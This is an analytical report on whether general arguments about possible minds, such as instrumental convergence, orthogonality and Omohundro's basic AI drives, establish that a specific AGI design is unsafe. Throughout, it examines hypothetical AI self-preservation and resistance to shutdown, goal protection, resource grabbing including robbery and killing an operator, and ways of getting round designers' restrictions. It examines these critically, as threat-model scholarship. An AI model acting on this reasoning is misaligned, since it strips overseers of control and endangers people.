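# Can general arguments about all possible intelligences settle whether a particular AGI design is safe?

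## What is a general argument about intelligences, and when does it apply to one design?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that could do most of the intellectual work people do. To find out whether such a machine would be safe, researchers can study one system's parts, its training, and the place where it will run. They can also make a general argument, which is an argument about intelligence itself whose conclusions are meant to hold for every sufficiently capable system, or nearly every one, whoever builds it. General arguments are appealing because nobody can inspect a machine that doesn't exist yet, and these arguments don't require the details of a design. But applying a conclusion about all or most intelligences to a particular machine can go wrong in several ways.

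In this report, a design means one specific system, defined by its architecture, its training and the setting in which it runs. Architecture means the kinds of parts a system has and how they work together, apart from anything it has learned. Two chatbots with the same architecture are different designs if their makers trained them on different data or gave only one of them access to a bank account.

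### The space of possible minds

General arguments cover the space of possible minds, an imaginary collection of every system that could count as intelligent. The philosopher Aaron Sloman proposed mapping its structure in 1984. In *The Universe of Minds*, Yampolskiy (2014) treats every mind as a program. A program is a string of binary digits, which is a whole number, so each mind has its own number, though not every number encodes a mind. On this view, the roughly 100 billion humans who have ever lived form one small, homogeneous cluster, and the minds that engineers design form another tiny region.

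People are used to generalising about minds because they have only dealt with human minds, where it works. LessWrong's *Mind design space* points out that one can say a good deal about a stranger, for example that they have the standard senses, feel anger and sadness, and speak a language. Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, explains why. If a biological adaptation needs ten genes and half the population carries each one, only one individual in 1,024 has all ten, and the adaptation almost never works. Complex machinery in a sexually reproducing species therefore has to be close to universal. This makes humans alike enough to generalise about, but no such mechanism covers AI as a whole, and Yudkowsky suggests that two AI designs might resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia.

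In a 2008 passage that Gyges quotes and criticises in *Counting Arguments and AI*, Yudkowsky considered all the minds whose makeup fits into a trillion bits. There could be as many as two to the trillionth power of them, a number about 300 billion digits long. This gives a claim that all these minds have some property that many chances to be false, and gives a claim that at least one of them has it as many chances to be true. Yudkowsky advised against generalising over the whole space of minds.

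More possible minds give a universal claim about minds more chances to be false, but they don't necessarily make it more likely to be false. For example, no mind can losslessly shorten every file of n bits, because there are 2ⁿ such files and only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter ones to turn them into. This holds however many possible minds there are. The huge number of possible minds is a reason to doubt the kind of generalisation Yudkowsky was attacking, which rests on someone's failure to imagine an exception, usually after asking "what would I do in its place?"

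Yudkowsky is also one of the best-known defenders of general arguments, a position logically compatible with his 2008 warning. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the website of his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares AIs to drivers, nearly all of whom have to stop for fuel, whatever their destination. This is a claim about nearly all AIs rather than every one, and Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, a later restatement of the warning, explicitly allows claims about most minds. The book's central prediction is narrower still, and covers only superintelligence made with "anything remotely like current techniques". Gyges sees the 2008 passage as the start of a long-running mistake, in which people count the bad minds and then reason as if engineers picked minds at random from all the possible ones.

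### Tendencies, impossibility theorems and guarantees

General arguments about AI aim at three quite different sorts of conclusion.

One kind of general claim describes a tendency, meaning something that systems will do by default. Arguments for tendencies usually start by distinguishing final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it wants because they help with something else. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, imagines an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Even if it doesn't value its own survival for its own sake, it has an instrumental reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't count sand while it is off. The instrumental convergence thesis is the general claim that a few instrumental goals, such as survival and resources, serve a very wide range of final goals. The "basic AI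 drives" that Stephen Omohundro described in 2008 are also tendencies. He defined them as tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", so a designer who successfully counteracts a drive has not refuted his claim.

Bostrom mentions two other ways to predict what an advanced AI will want. If its designers can reliably give it the goal they intend, it will pursue that goal. If they copy it from a human brain, it may inherit that human's motives. Both predictions require facts about a particular project. A forecaster who lacks those facts can rely only on convergent instrumental reasons.

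Impossibility theorems are another kind of general argument. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey, defines them as proofs that nobody can solve a certain problem as stated, or that nobody can solve a certain set of problems "in general". The standard example is the proof that no procedure can check every program for safety. *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (2025) goes much further. It presents a theorem that supposedly leaves "no computational escape routes", and it claims that training a model on written principles, having AIs debate one another, and studying the internals of neural networks are all bound to fail.

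The remaining sort is a guarantee of safety, which can also be perfectly general. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* gives the example of someone who believes that an AI built to make paperclips would think the goal over, reject it as stupid, and come to value all sapient life. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel held a similar view. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), he suspected that a highly intelligent system, free to revise its goals as it learned, would be very unlikely to end up wanting to turn every molecule into an image of Mickey Mouse. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this, and added that the other side had none for the possibility of such a system. If a guarantee of this kind held, nobody would need to examine any design. The same is true of a pessimistic claim, also on Arbital's list, that every AI ends up pursuing only its own survival.

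### From the claim to the machine

How much any of these results implies about one machine depends less on its subject than on its logical form.

The simplest general argument is a universal claim, which applies to every design that meets its conditions. Checking those conditions can be harder than it looks, because a theorem's conditions are idealised and may not describe a real machine. In *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators*, the arguments against written principles and against debate both rely on the premise that the method requires "universal approximation". In mathematics, this is ordinarily a property of a whole family of networks, which can match any well-behaved function as closely as one likes if the networks may grow without limit. A single trained network has a fixed size and computes a single function. However rigorous the proof, anyone who wants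 to apply the theorem to that network first has to show that the network meets the condition.

An existence claim, such as the orthogonality thesis, is much weaker. The thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. *General purpose intelligence*, an essay defending the thesis, restates it as a claim about which agents can exist, and Arbital notes that the space of possible AIs contains nice ones as well as paperclip-makers. For a particular machine, the thesis implies only that intelligence does not by itself make it benevolent. If the thesis is true, it rules out the guarantee Goertzel hoped for, but it doesn't establish how likely any outcome is. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that even if no law ties motivation to intelligence, the motives of superintelligent systems could still turn out to be strongly correlated, as human motives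 are.

Worst-case theorems are existence claims. "No procedure gets every case right" means that for each procedure there is at least one case it gets wrong. The theorem doesn't show whether a particular case is one of those. Yudkowsky gives the example that no method can tell, for an arbitrary program, whether it performs multiplication, yet chip-makers sell chips that multiply reliably because they choose designs they can understand. Likewise, a civil engineer never has to judge whether an arbitrary heap of steel would carry a 30-ton truck. The engineer needs one bridge that will, and can add a safety margin to avoid having to know the exact breaking load.

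This avoids the theorem but does not yet prove that the system is safe. It also requires builders to understand what they are building, and the same chapter warns of researchers who combine working algorithms without knowing why the combination works. Their system may be checkable in principle even though nobody understands it well enough to check it.

That leaves majority claims, such as "most possible designs are unsafe" or "most goals give an agent reason to seek resources". These cause the most trouble, partly because writers switch between stronger and weaker versions of them. Bostrom introduces instrumental convergence with goals that "almost any intelligent agent" is likely to pursue, but then states the thesis itself in terms of "many intelligent agents", which is a much weaker claim. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, contends that the argument for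 AI catastrophe needs a strong version of the thesis, which none of its leading defences establishes. Even if the strong version were true and "most" meant 99 per cent, that figure would apply to a given design only if the builder had, in effect, picked the design at random from the same pool, with the same weights, used in the count.

### A thousand designs

Suppose there are 1,000 possible designs for a machine and 990 of them are unsafe. A builder who picks one at random has a 1 per cent chance of getting a safe design, so the claim that most designs are unsafe is a strong reason to expect the chosen one to be unsafe.

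Now suppose the builder has a test that correlates with safety. It passes 9 of the 10 safe designs and wrongly passes 99 of the 990 unsafe ones. A random pick from the 108 designs that pass is safe about 8 per cent of the time, which is eight times better than blind choice but still terrible. If a sharper test passes the same 9 safe designs but only 9 unsafe ones, half of the 18 that pass are safe, even though the space still holds 990 unsafe designs.

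Odds make the relation plainer:

odds of safety after the test = odds before the test × (pass rate of safe designs ÷ pass rate of unsafe designs)

The odds start at 1 to 99. The weaker test multiplies them by 9 and gives 1 to 11, and the sharper one multiplies them by 99 and gives even odds. To be 99 per cent sure, the builder would need a test with a ratio of 9,801. So the majority claim still matters when the builder uses a test to choose, because it determines how good the test has to be. This also explains why the size of the space matters so much to anyone who takes the whole of it as the starting point. If the initial odds were one to two to the billionth power, no test that anybody could run would make a meaningful difference. Gyges likewise concludes that, on those assumptions, no amount of empirical understanding could close the gap.

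Before we can say what most designs are like, we have to decide what counts as one design. Yampolskiy proves that there are infinitely many minds by taking one and adding a delay of one nanosecond after each computational step, then two, and so on. He counts each version as a new mind. If each of the 10 safe designs in the example comes in 1,000 speeds and each of the 990 unsafe designs in only one, then 10,000 of the 10,990 designs, or 91 per cent, are safe. The majority has gone from unsafe to safe only because the designs were counted differently. A claim about most designs therefore has no definite meaning without a rule for counting them, and the count predicts what builders will get only if it resembles the way they actually arrive at designs.

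The engineers may not choose from the full list. Suppose they consider only 20 designs close to a machine that already works, and 8 of those are safe. Even a random pick would then be safe 40 per cent of the time, and the figure of 990 would not affect the calculation. But someone has to study those 20 designs to learn that 8 are safe.

Goertzel made this objection long before the current generation of AI systems. He described it in the dialogue with Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute (the research group where Yudkowsky worked). Goertzel recalled asking Anna Salamon, a guest lecturer at Rutgers in 2010, why an AGI without an explicit theory of friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. By his account, Salamon answered that a random pick from mind space has effectively no chance of being friendly. Goertzel replied that people were proposing to build a roughly human-like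 architecture with a friendly-looking goal system, raise it with care and bring it into society, not to pick a mind at random. Muehlhauser conceded that the claim still lacked a clear, formal published argument that satisfied him.

Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea*, had already written down a better version of Salamon's argument. It adds a step in which the AGI probably goes through a "hard takeoff", a very rapid rise in capability, and comes out with an architecture "drawn from the vast majority of mind-architectures" that do not suit human values. The argument depends on this step, because if the takeoff scrambles whatever the builders selected for, the count over the whole space of designs becomes relevant again, however carefully they chose at the start. Goertzel thought the reasoning made sense if one accepted the premises, but did not accept them. Goertzel's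 own plan also has a gap, because choosing a goal system that looks friendly amounts to running a test like the one in the example, and the dialogue gives no estimate of how many unsafe designs would pass it.

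## What did Omohundro claim about AI systems of any design?

In his case for worrying about advanced AI, Omohundro starts with a system that has a goal and considers what it would do to achieve that goal. His argument doesn't depend on counting minds or on anyone picking one at random. If the reasoning is sound, it applies even to a machine that careful engineers built on purpose, so Goertzel's reply to Salamon doesn't answer it.

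Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, described drives that he expected to find in sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design". The paper appeared in the proceedings of the first AGI conference in February 2008. In his talk in Memphis that March, later posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he claimed slightly less. He said that "almost every" sufficiently powerful system would converge on one kind of architecture, and that the drives would come with it. He included all the systems discussed at the conference.

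In the talk, Omohundro defined an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions in the world most likely to accomplish it. It didn't matter to him whether the system was built with neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. His claim about "any design" therefore covers any architecture, but only if the system has a goal about the world and chooses its actions this way.

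Some very capable programs fail that condition. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that a chess program's goal has meaning only inside the search space its programmers defined, so extra computing power could never lead it to look for moves outside that space. This is right about ordinary chess programs. A program that searches board positions doesn't represent its own power cable, and more hardware only lets it search the same kind of positions more deeply. But Omohundro was talking about a robot with the goal of winning games in a world where somebody can unplug it. The objection shows that a program can play superhuman chess and still fall outside his argument.

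### The chess robot, step by step

Omohundro (2008) opens with a chess-playing robot because it sounds harmless, and argues that the robot will be dangerous unless somebody designs it very carefully.

The argument begins with self-improvement. A robot that makes its search algorithm more efficient does the work once and plays better from then on, so changing its own software can be among the most valuable actions open to it. This assumes that the robot can change itself and foresee what the change will do. Its goal must also reach far enough into the future to justify the effort, since a robot that cared only about its next move would have little reason to spend a week rewriting its code.

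Omohundro saw that modifying itself could be dangerous for the robot, because if a change subtly alters its goals, it may behave badly by its present standards for the rest of its existence. He concluded that the robot would study itself closely before changing anything. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, thinks the same danger could lead an AI to avoid self-improvement altogether. He argues that whether an AI will want to improve itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: to improve itself, to recognise the risk from misaligned AI, and to align an improved AI with its own goals. An AI that can build a smarter successor, and knows that the successor might not share its goals, has a reason to wait until it can solve that problem. Salib argues that the safer orderings are much more likely than the dangerous ones. If he is right that the order matters, then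 having a goal is not enough to make an AI improve itself, however likely each ordering is.

Omohundro next argues that the robot will want to clarify its goal, which its programmers may have left implicit in a complicated algorithm. If the robot expects its future versions to modify themselves too, it will want them to do so in service of its present goal, so it has a reason to write that goal down explicitly. This assumes that the robot can reason about its successors and that it has a definite goal to clarify.

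He then argues that the explicit goal will take the form of a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is. Suppose a system prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will drive in circles, burning fuel and never ending up better off by its own standards. An adversary could also offer it a series of bets that it would accept one by one but that together guarantee a loss. Economic competition and natural selection remove only the weaknesses that some rival is exploiting now. A self-improving AI would look for all its possible weaknesses and remove them, if doing so didn't take too many resources, until it behaved like an expected-utility maximiser. This argument depends on full consistency being worth the resources needed to achieve it, and Bostrom, otherwise an ally, doubts that as a general rule. An agent that meets no clever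 bookmakers, or refuses to bet, loses little by having some incoherent beliefs.

Once the chess robot has a utility function, it will protect that function from changes. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, gives the example of someone who tries to make the robot value checkers as well. The robot resists, because it would play less chess if it also played checkers. It will also protect itself, because it can't win any more games if someone unplugs it. If it believes that the roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to kill the roboticist, because a utility function about chess includes no penalty for murder.

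A similar argument applies to acquiring resources. More computing power would improve the robot's chess, and money would buy chess books and tutors, so the robot has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. It will also try to use its resources efficiently. Under Omohundro's "resource balance principle", the robot should move computing power between its parts until an extra unit would add the same expected utility in each. If another hour of processing would add three wins if spent on openings and one if spent on endgames, the robot should shift time from endgames to openings until the gains are equal.

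These last two steps assume that survival and resources help the robot achieve its goals, and that nothing else it values weighs against getting them. They don't depend on most of the earlier steps. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reduces the case for self-protection to the argument that a machine that wants to play good chess should try to stay on, because it will play none if switched off. He adds that his nine-year-old nephew can easily explain this to friends. This version doesn't rely on utility functions or self-improvement, so refuting the step about utility functions would not refute it.

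### What would count as counteracting a drive?

Omohundro's qualification, "unless explicitly counteracted", leaves designers much less room than it seems to. He argued in the talk that if designers denied the robot access to its own machine code, a powerful system would treat that barrier as one more problem to solve. If they instead gave it a revulsion against changing itself, he expected it to get around this as well, perhaps by building a separate agent to do the computations it was averse to doing, or by adding a layer of software that it could edit without touching its source code.

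His answer on revulsion fits badly with the rest of his argument. If the robot dislikes all self-modification, including modification by proxy, then that aversion is one of its goals, and Omohundro has just explained why a system protects its goals. The robot would have no more reason to evade the aversion than to give up chess. His answer is more plausible if the designers specify the aversion too narrowly, for example as a dislike of editing one particular file. A capable system may well then find the loophole of modifying itself by proxy.

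Omohundro favours putting "prosocial terms" into the utility function, backed by laws and enforcement like those that restrain human sociopaths. Those terms can have loopholes too. For example, a system forbidden to kill the roboticist could still lock the roboticist out of the building. So on Omohundro's account, a designer can counteract a drive but must still show that the safeguard covers such loopholes.

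### Exceptions, and a dispute about timing

In the talk, Omohundro acknowledged three cases in which a system would want to change its utility function. First, the function may refer to itself. If the goal is to maximise the time during which the utility function stored inside the system has the value zero, the best way to satisfy it is to overwrite the stored function. Second, the function may take up so much memory that the system gains by deleting parts it never expects to use. The third case, which he credited to Carl Shulman, comes from game theory. A system can add a desire for revenge to its goals and show this to its rivals, which may deter an attack because the threat is credible even though carrying it out would harm the system.

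Omohundro treated "wireheading" separately. The name comes from rats with wires in their pleasure centres, which pressed a button for stimulation and refused food. A chess robot whose goal is to make the number in its win counter as large as possible can increase the number without playing chess, but changing the counter achieves nothing if the robot's goal is to win actual games. So two robots that play identical chess in the laboratory could behave very differently once they can edit their own memory.

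By 2013 Omohundro had more examples of systems that might accept new goals. A very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, a defeated military system might change its goals to avoid destruction, and a criminal one might agree to value obeying the law. He still called such situations "rare and artificial". That seems wrong for any system whose makers can shut it down or retrain it, since it is in roughly the same position as the defeated system. Its drive to survive may then favour accepting new goals, despite its drive to preserve its current ones, and which drive is stronger depends on the setting.

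Bostrom's list of exceptions overlaps with this one. He adds that an agent may change its goals to win the trust of partners, to please others who care what its goals are, or to become a certain kind of agent, such as a compassionate one. He still regards goal preservation as in a sense more basic than survival. A software agent can copy itself or change bodies, so it may not care whether a particular copy continues, as long as something with the same goals does.

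Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, directly dispute the claim about goal preservation. An agent is means-rational if it takes suitable means to the ends it has. They argue that an agent which abandons a goal is not means-irrational, because by the time it fails to pursue the goal, it no longer has that goal.

A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the paper simplified one of its examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal and never finish. She paints on the first day without pressing the button, and on the second day she no longer cares. Southan and colleagues hold that Marian is never irrational in her choice of means. The critic says she is irrational when she decides against the button, because she still wants a blue wall and knows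 she is making sure there won't be one. The paper's reply is that rationality about means lets people set themselves up to fail at a goal they will no longer have by the time they fail.

Another participant put the issue in terms of how an agent scores the future. Let s₁, s₂ and so on be the states of the world at successive times, V₀ the agent's present way of valuing them, and V₁, V₂ and so on the ways it will value them later. It could add up either of these:

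present goal throughout: V₀(s₁) + V₀(s₂) + V₀(s₃) + …

whatever goal it has at the time: V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂) + V₃(s₃) + …

An agent that maximises the top sum has a reason to keep its goal, while one that maximises the bottom sum would rather switch immediately to a goal that is very easy to satisfy. Southan replied that the paper assumes neither kind of agent and makes no prediction about what an AI will do. It claims only that abandoning a goal is not irrational.

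The critic seems right about any agent that chooses actions for their effect on the wall. For such an agent, keeping the goal is a means to a blue wall, just as keeping the brush is. Omohundro's robot is such an agent by definition, so his conclusion holds, but it depends on an assumption about how the robot scores the future that rationality alone may not justify. Southan describes the paper's target as narrow and accepts that a superintelligence might keep its goals for other reasons. An argument from those reasons would cover fewer systems than Omohundro and Bostrom wanted.

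### Bostrom's two theses and the word "implying"

Bostrom rebuilt the argument in 2012 around the orthogonality thesis and the instrumental convergence thesis. The orthogonality thesis is that intelligence and final goals can vary independently. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means, so a highly intelligent agent could lack moral insight entirely. He allows some exceptions, such as a very simple system that may not have the memory for complicated goals, or a mind that urgently wants to be stupid and might not stay intelligent for long. He also warns in a footnote that the thesis doesn't mean it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence any goal one likes.

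In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012), Goertzel questioned why anyone should care what is possible "in principle". He instead proposed an Interdependency Thesis, which holds that intelligence and final goals are strongly correlated in the systems that actually come to exist. Bostrom's thesis is compatible with this because it is only a claim about what is possible.

The instrumental convergence thesis is Bostrom's version of the drives. He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge that willpower might resist. He points out that people don't have a drive to file their tax returns, although filing them helps with many goals.

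His thesis is that some instrumental values would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations, "implying" that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those values.

Goertzel accepted that something can be useful for many goals, but not that the agents people build will therefore pursue it. He thought this inference made sense only for agents produced by a process like natural selection, not for agents that engineers designed carefully. Muehlhauser answered that an intelligent system plans rather than just following fixed rules. It works out which actions will probably fulfil its goals, so it will pursue whatever it sees to be useful. If its designers add rules against some of these pursuits, he argued, a superhuman system will look for a way around them.

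Goertzel replied that a "wide range" of goals is much less than nearly all feasible goals, and that only a claim about nearly all of them would let anyone know what to expect from the AGIs people will actually build. He also doubted that "optimising" is a useful description of a superhuman mind. A dog might describe a human as an "eating and mating power", which is accurate but leaves out most of what humans do.

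Muehlhauser's answer closes part of the gap. If a system plans and sees that staying switched on helps, it has some reason to stay on. But a planner picks its best option, and an option can raise the chance of success without being the best. Suppose the chess robot wins half its games and has one free hour. Using the hour to get more computing power would raise its win rate to 55 per cent, while studying endgames would raise it to 60, so the robot studies endgames. Bostrom's own examples support this. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own, and a sea squirt larva digests part of its brain after attaching itself to a rock.

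Even the claim that something "would help" achieve a goal depends on what it is compared with. Sharadin (2024) argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument requires a theory of what it is to promote a goal, and that the dangerous form of convergence isn't supported by either of the main kinds of theory, one based on probability and the other on fit.

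Thorstad separates three claims that people tend to run together:

- *Goal Realization*: several values would increase an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those values.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

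Bostrom's first clause is Goal Realization and his second is Goal Pursuit. Only Catastrophic Goal Pursuit supports the conclusion that AI will take over. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money but, out of concern for other people, fairness and the law, wouldn't rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught. Most people pursue some money and influence, but very few try to rule the world, and Thorstad thinks this is partly because the idea doesn't appeal to them.

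A defender can answer that the chess robot has no such scruples, since it values only chess. That is true, but the question is then whether real systems will be like the chess robot. Almost any AI will be misaligned to some extent, like Thorstad's example of a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea. Catastrophe requires much worse misalignment, such as an agent that gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering humans, or one that values some other goal above everything else combined.

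Thorstad doubts that systems with a broad grasp of human morality will go wrong that badly. Thorstad told GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave the right moral reasons. This shows that it could recognise what was wrong with the plan, but it is weak evidence about what an agent able to carry out the plan would do, and a system can know what people value without sharing those values.

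How many resources an agent would gather also depends on its circumstances. Bostrom argues that even an agent with the modest goal of making 32 paperclips might gather resources without limit, because it could always use more of them to check again that there are 32. This holds only if the agent has nothing better to do and gives up nothing that matters to get the resources. His strongest claims about resources concern a superintelligence that has mature technology for settling space and no serious rivals. He says that agents without easy ways to get and use resources may often find it not worth the effort.

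### Could appear, or very likely will

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) split Omohundro's thesis into a weak claim, that an AI of a generic design could end up with the drives, and a strong claim, that it very likely would. They consider the weak claim nearly certain. Omohundro describes a way for an AI to develop the drives in which every step makes it better at its original goal, so nothing in its programming would prevent it. Only unusual or specially tailored goals would safely rule the drives out.

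Armstrong and colleagues test the strong claim against humans. If an AI could have any motivation a human can have, then humans should show the drives too, and many don't. Plenty of people turn down high-powered careers, and some refuse on principle to become more rational. Armstrong and colleagues cite the Puritan John Cotton, who warned that learning and wit make a person fitter to serve Satan. Omohundro had used the human self-improvement industry, worth $8 billion by his figure, as evidence for his view, but then people who don't want to improve themselves should count as evidence against it.

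Humans are only a partial counterexample, though, because they can't rewrite their own brains or copy themselves, and hardly any of them could seize much power. The strong claim could still hold if superintelligent AIs had motives unlike those of a large part of humanity, or if ordinary people would develop the drives once they became superintelligent. Armstrong and colleagues think either is possible, but say Omohundro gives no real evidence for them.

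They identify three further assumptions. The first is that becoming harder to exploit is worth the risks of becoming an expected-utility maximiser. An agent that doesn't fully understand its own values might reasonably worry that writing them down as a utility function would leave some out for good, since a maximiser sacrifices whatever the function omits. The second is that realistic AIs will be similar enough for general claims to cover nearly all of them, which is more plausible if their goals are simpler than human morality. The third is that the drives will be so strong that an AI gives up everything else for them, which is close to what Thorstad later called Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

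Armstrong and colleagues add one consideration in Omohundro's favour. Critics at conferences kept proposing easy ways to remove the danger, and defenders found a flaw in every one. If experts often come up with bad counterarguments, the next obvious one is probably bad too. That is a good reason to distrust a quick fix, but it has less force against someone who grants that the drives could appear and asks why they are likely.

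They also suggest reading the paper as a simplified model. Supply and demand curves describe idealised buyers and sellers. Real shoppers are careless, but the curves are still useful because an economist can ask how a particular market differs from the model. Omohundro's agent could be used in the same way. An AI's designers would explain how and why their system departs from it, then work out whether the departure makes the system safer.

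For the chess robot, that means checking the premises. A robot that cares only about its current game has a reason to stop anyone unplugging it during that game, but none afterward. A robot that values its own survival for its own sake also departs from the model, and it would resist being unplugged even if nobody ever played chess again.

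## Must a capable system behave as if it maximises a utility function?

If becoming more capable forced a system to maximise expected utility, the simplified agent in Omohundro's argument would describe every powerful AI, whatever its architecture. Omohundro believed that it did, because he took a theorem from economics to show that an agent either behaves as if it maximises expected utility or can be exploited.

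His one-sentence case for self-protection doesn't need this premise, but the claim that all architectures converge does.

### What the expected-utility theorem says about preferences

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the theorem in the 1940s. It concerns choices between lotteries, meaning lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. They proved that an agent's choices fit the maximisation of expected utility if, and only if, its preferences meet four conditions, or axioms:

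- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one, prefers the other, or is exactly indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Independence*: if it prefers X to Y, it still prefers X when both options come with the same chance of getting Z instead.
- *Continuity*: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it would give up Y for a gamble between X and Z when the chance of Z is small enough, and would keep Y when that chance is large enough.

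The utility numbers come from the robot's choices. On a scale where a win has a utility of 1 and a loss 0, a draw has a utility of 0.4 if the chess robot is indifferent between a certain draw and a gamble with a 40 per cent chance of winning and a 60 per cent chance of losing. A risky opening that leads to a win half the time, a draw 20 per cent of the time and a loss otherwise then has an expected utility of 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.58. A solid opening with a 30 per cent chance of a win and a 60 per cent chance of a draw has an expected utility of 0.54, so the robot plays the risky one. It needn't store these numbers or do this sum, because the theorem concerns only the pattern of its choices.

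The theorem does not show that any agent meets the four conditions. Applying it to AI requires a reason to think capable systems will meet them, and the usual reason is that violating them wastes resources.

### The money pump

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay £1 to swap any of these for one it prefers. It starts with C and £9. It pays a trader £1 to swap C for B, another £1 to swap B for A, and another £1 to swap A for C. It now has C again, but only £6. After nine swaps it has C and no money, although it preferred each item it received to the one it gave up.

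Omohundro argued that a self-improving system would remove such a flaw before anyone offered the first swap. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, gives a version that doesn't require the system to modify itself. In this version, developers will work hard to make AI competent and will keep the most competent systems, and being exploitable makes a system less competent.

Bales divides the argument into three premises: that breaking any of the axioms makes an agent exploitable, that AGI will avoid being exploitable, and that knowing an AGI maximises expected utility helps people predict what it will do. He argues that all three are false.

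### Breaking the axioms without losing anything

The money pump above exploits an agent whose preferences run in a circle, but not one that merely has no preference between some of its options. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) reviewed the theorems that AI safety writers cite and found none showing that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid sure losses. Dutch book arguments show that an agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that are certain to lose it money, but they don't limit what the agent prefers. The complete class theorem connects avoiding self-defeating policies with maximising expected utility, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

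In 2007, Omohundro tried to derive the expected utility theorem from a lack of vulnerabilities alone. Thornley finds that Omohundro overlooked completeness, and so treated preferences without cycles as if they ranked every option. Omohundro also overlooked continuity.

Thornley's example of an incomplete preference is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If someone is exactly indifferent between them, adding a dollar to the egg would make them choose it. If they still can't decide after the dollar is added, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, which completeness rules out.

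This agent can be money-pumped too. It holds the egg and the dollar, swaps them for the album, then swaps the album for the egg alone, and ends up a dollar poorer. Its preferences allow both swaps but don't require either, so it can avoid the loss by never choosing anything it ranks below an option it has already turned down. Having given up the egg and the dollar, it refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. Thornley proves that this policy defeats every money pump that exploits incomplete preferences, without making the agent act against its preferences. The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming, and that it can reason backwards from the last one.

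Such an agent isn't an expected-utility maximiser, because whether it will swap the album for the egg depends on what it turned down earlier. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes a maximiser as ranking its options without regard to its past choices.

Some defenders object to the title of Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* because they use "coherence theorem" for any result that links avoiding some kind of self-defeating behaviour to some kind of consistency, and several such results exist. One reader replied that Thornley needs a stronger case against completeness and against other ways of arguing for it. But the burden of proof seems to lie with defenders of Omohundro's conclusion. It covers almost every powerful system, so they have to show that almost every powerful system will have complete preferences. They could argue that developers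 will want decisive AIs and train away any gaps in their preferences. That may be true, but the argument would then rest on a prediction about what developers will do.

Bales adds that nobody has found a money pump for continuity. An agent that breaks this axiom may pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent chance of some catastrophe, and do the same when the chance is 1 per cent, or 0.1 per cent, and so on without end. Each penny buys a lower risk, so this isn't a sure loss, though it looks odd. An AI that gave infinite weight to infinite suffering might behave this way. A swindler would still have trouble robbing it, since the AI would consider whether the swindler was lying and whether its money would do more good elsewhere.

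### Is the repair worth the cost?

Circular preferences remain a weakness, but an agent may have good reason to tolerate them. Armstrong and colleagues point out that people are exploitable in theory but lose little in practice. People buy extended warranties and fall for marketing gimmicks, but they don't usually keep handing money to someone who is blatantly exploiting them.

Suppose an AI with circular preferences notices the trick after one round and never deals with that trader again. If it meets ten such traders, it loses £30. Suppose also that rewriting its values as a utility function carries a 1 per cent chance of permanently losing something it values at £10,000. The expected loss from rewriting is £100, so by its own standards the AI should keep its circular preferences. Armstrong and colleagues think the danger of rewriting grows as the AI improves itself, because a more powerful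 version would pursue the faulty function more effectively.

They also mention that calculating the expected utility of every action takes too much computation for any real agent, so real agents can get only part of the benefit. Agents may sometimes agree to give up full rationality to keep their group together.

A defender can reply that the loss may be much larger, since an AI that runs as a million copies, each of which falls for the trick once, loses £3 million. The AI may also understand its own values well enough to make the rewrite safe. And some incoherence wastes resources even when no trader is around, as with Omohundro's circling driver. Armstrong and colleagues accept that the pressure is strong where rivals are likely to find and exploit a weakness. So the strength of the pressure depends on the system's competitors, its scale and how well it understands itself, which vary between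 designs. Even strong pressure might only lead an agent to patch its worst flaws. A rule against buying back what it has just sold would stop the pump described above, and the agent could adopt that rule without having a utility function.

### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

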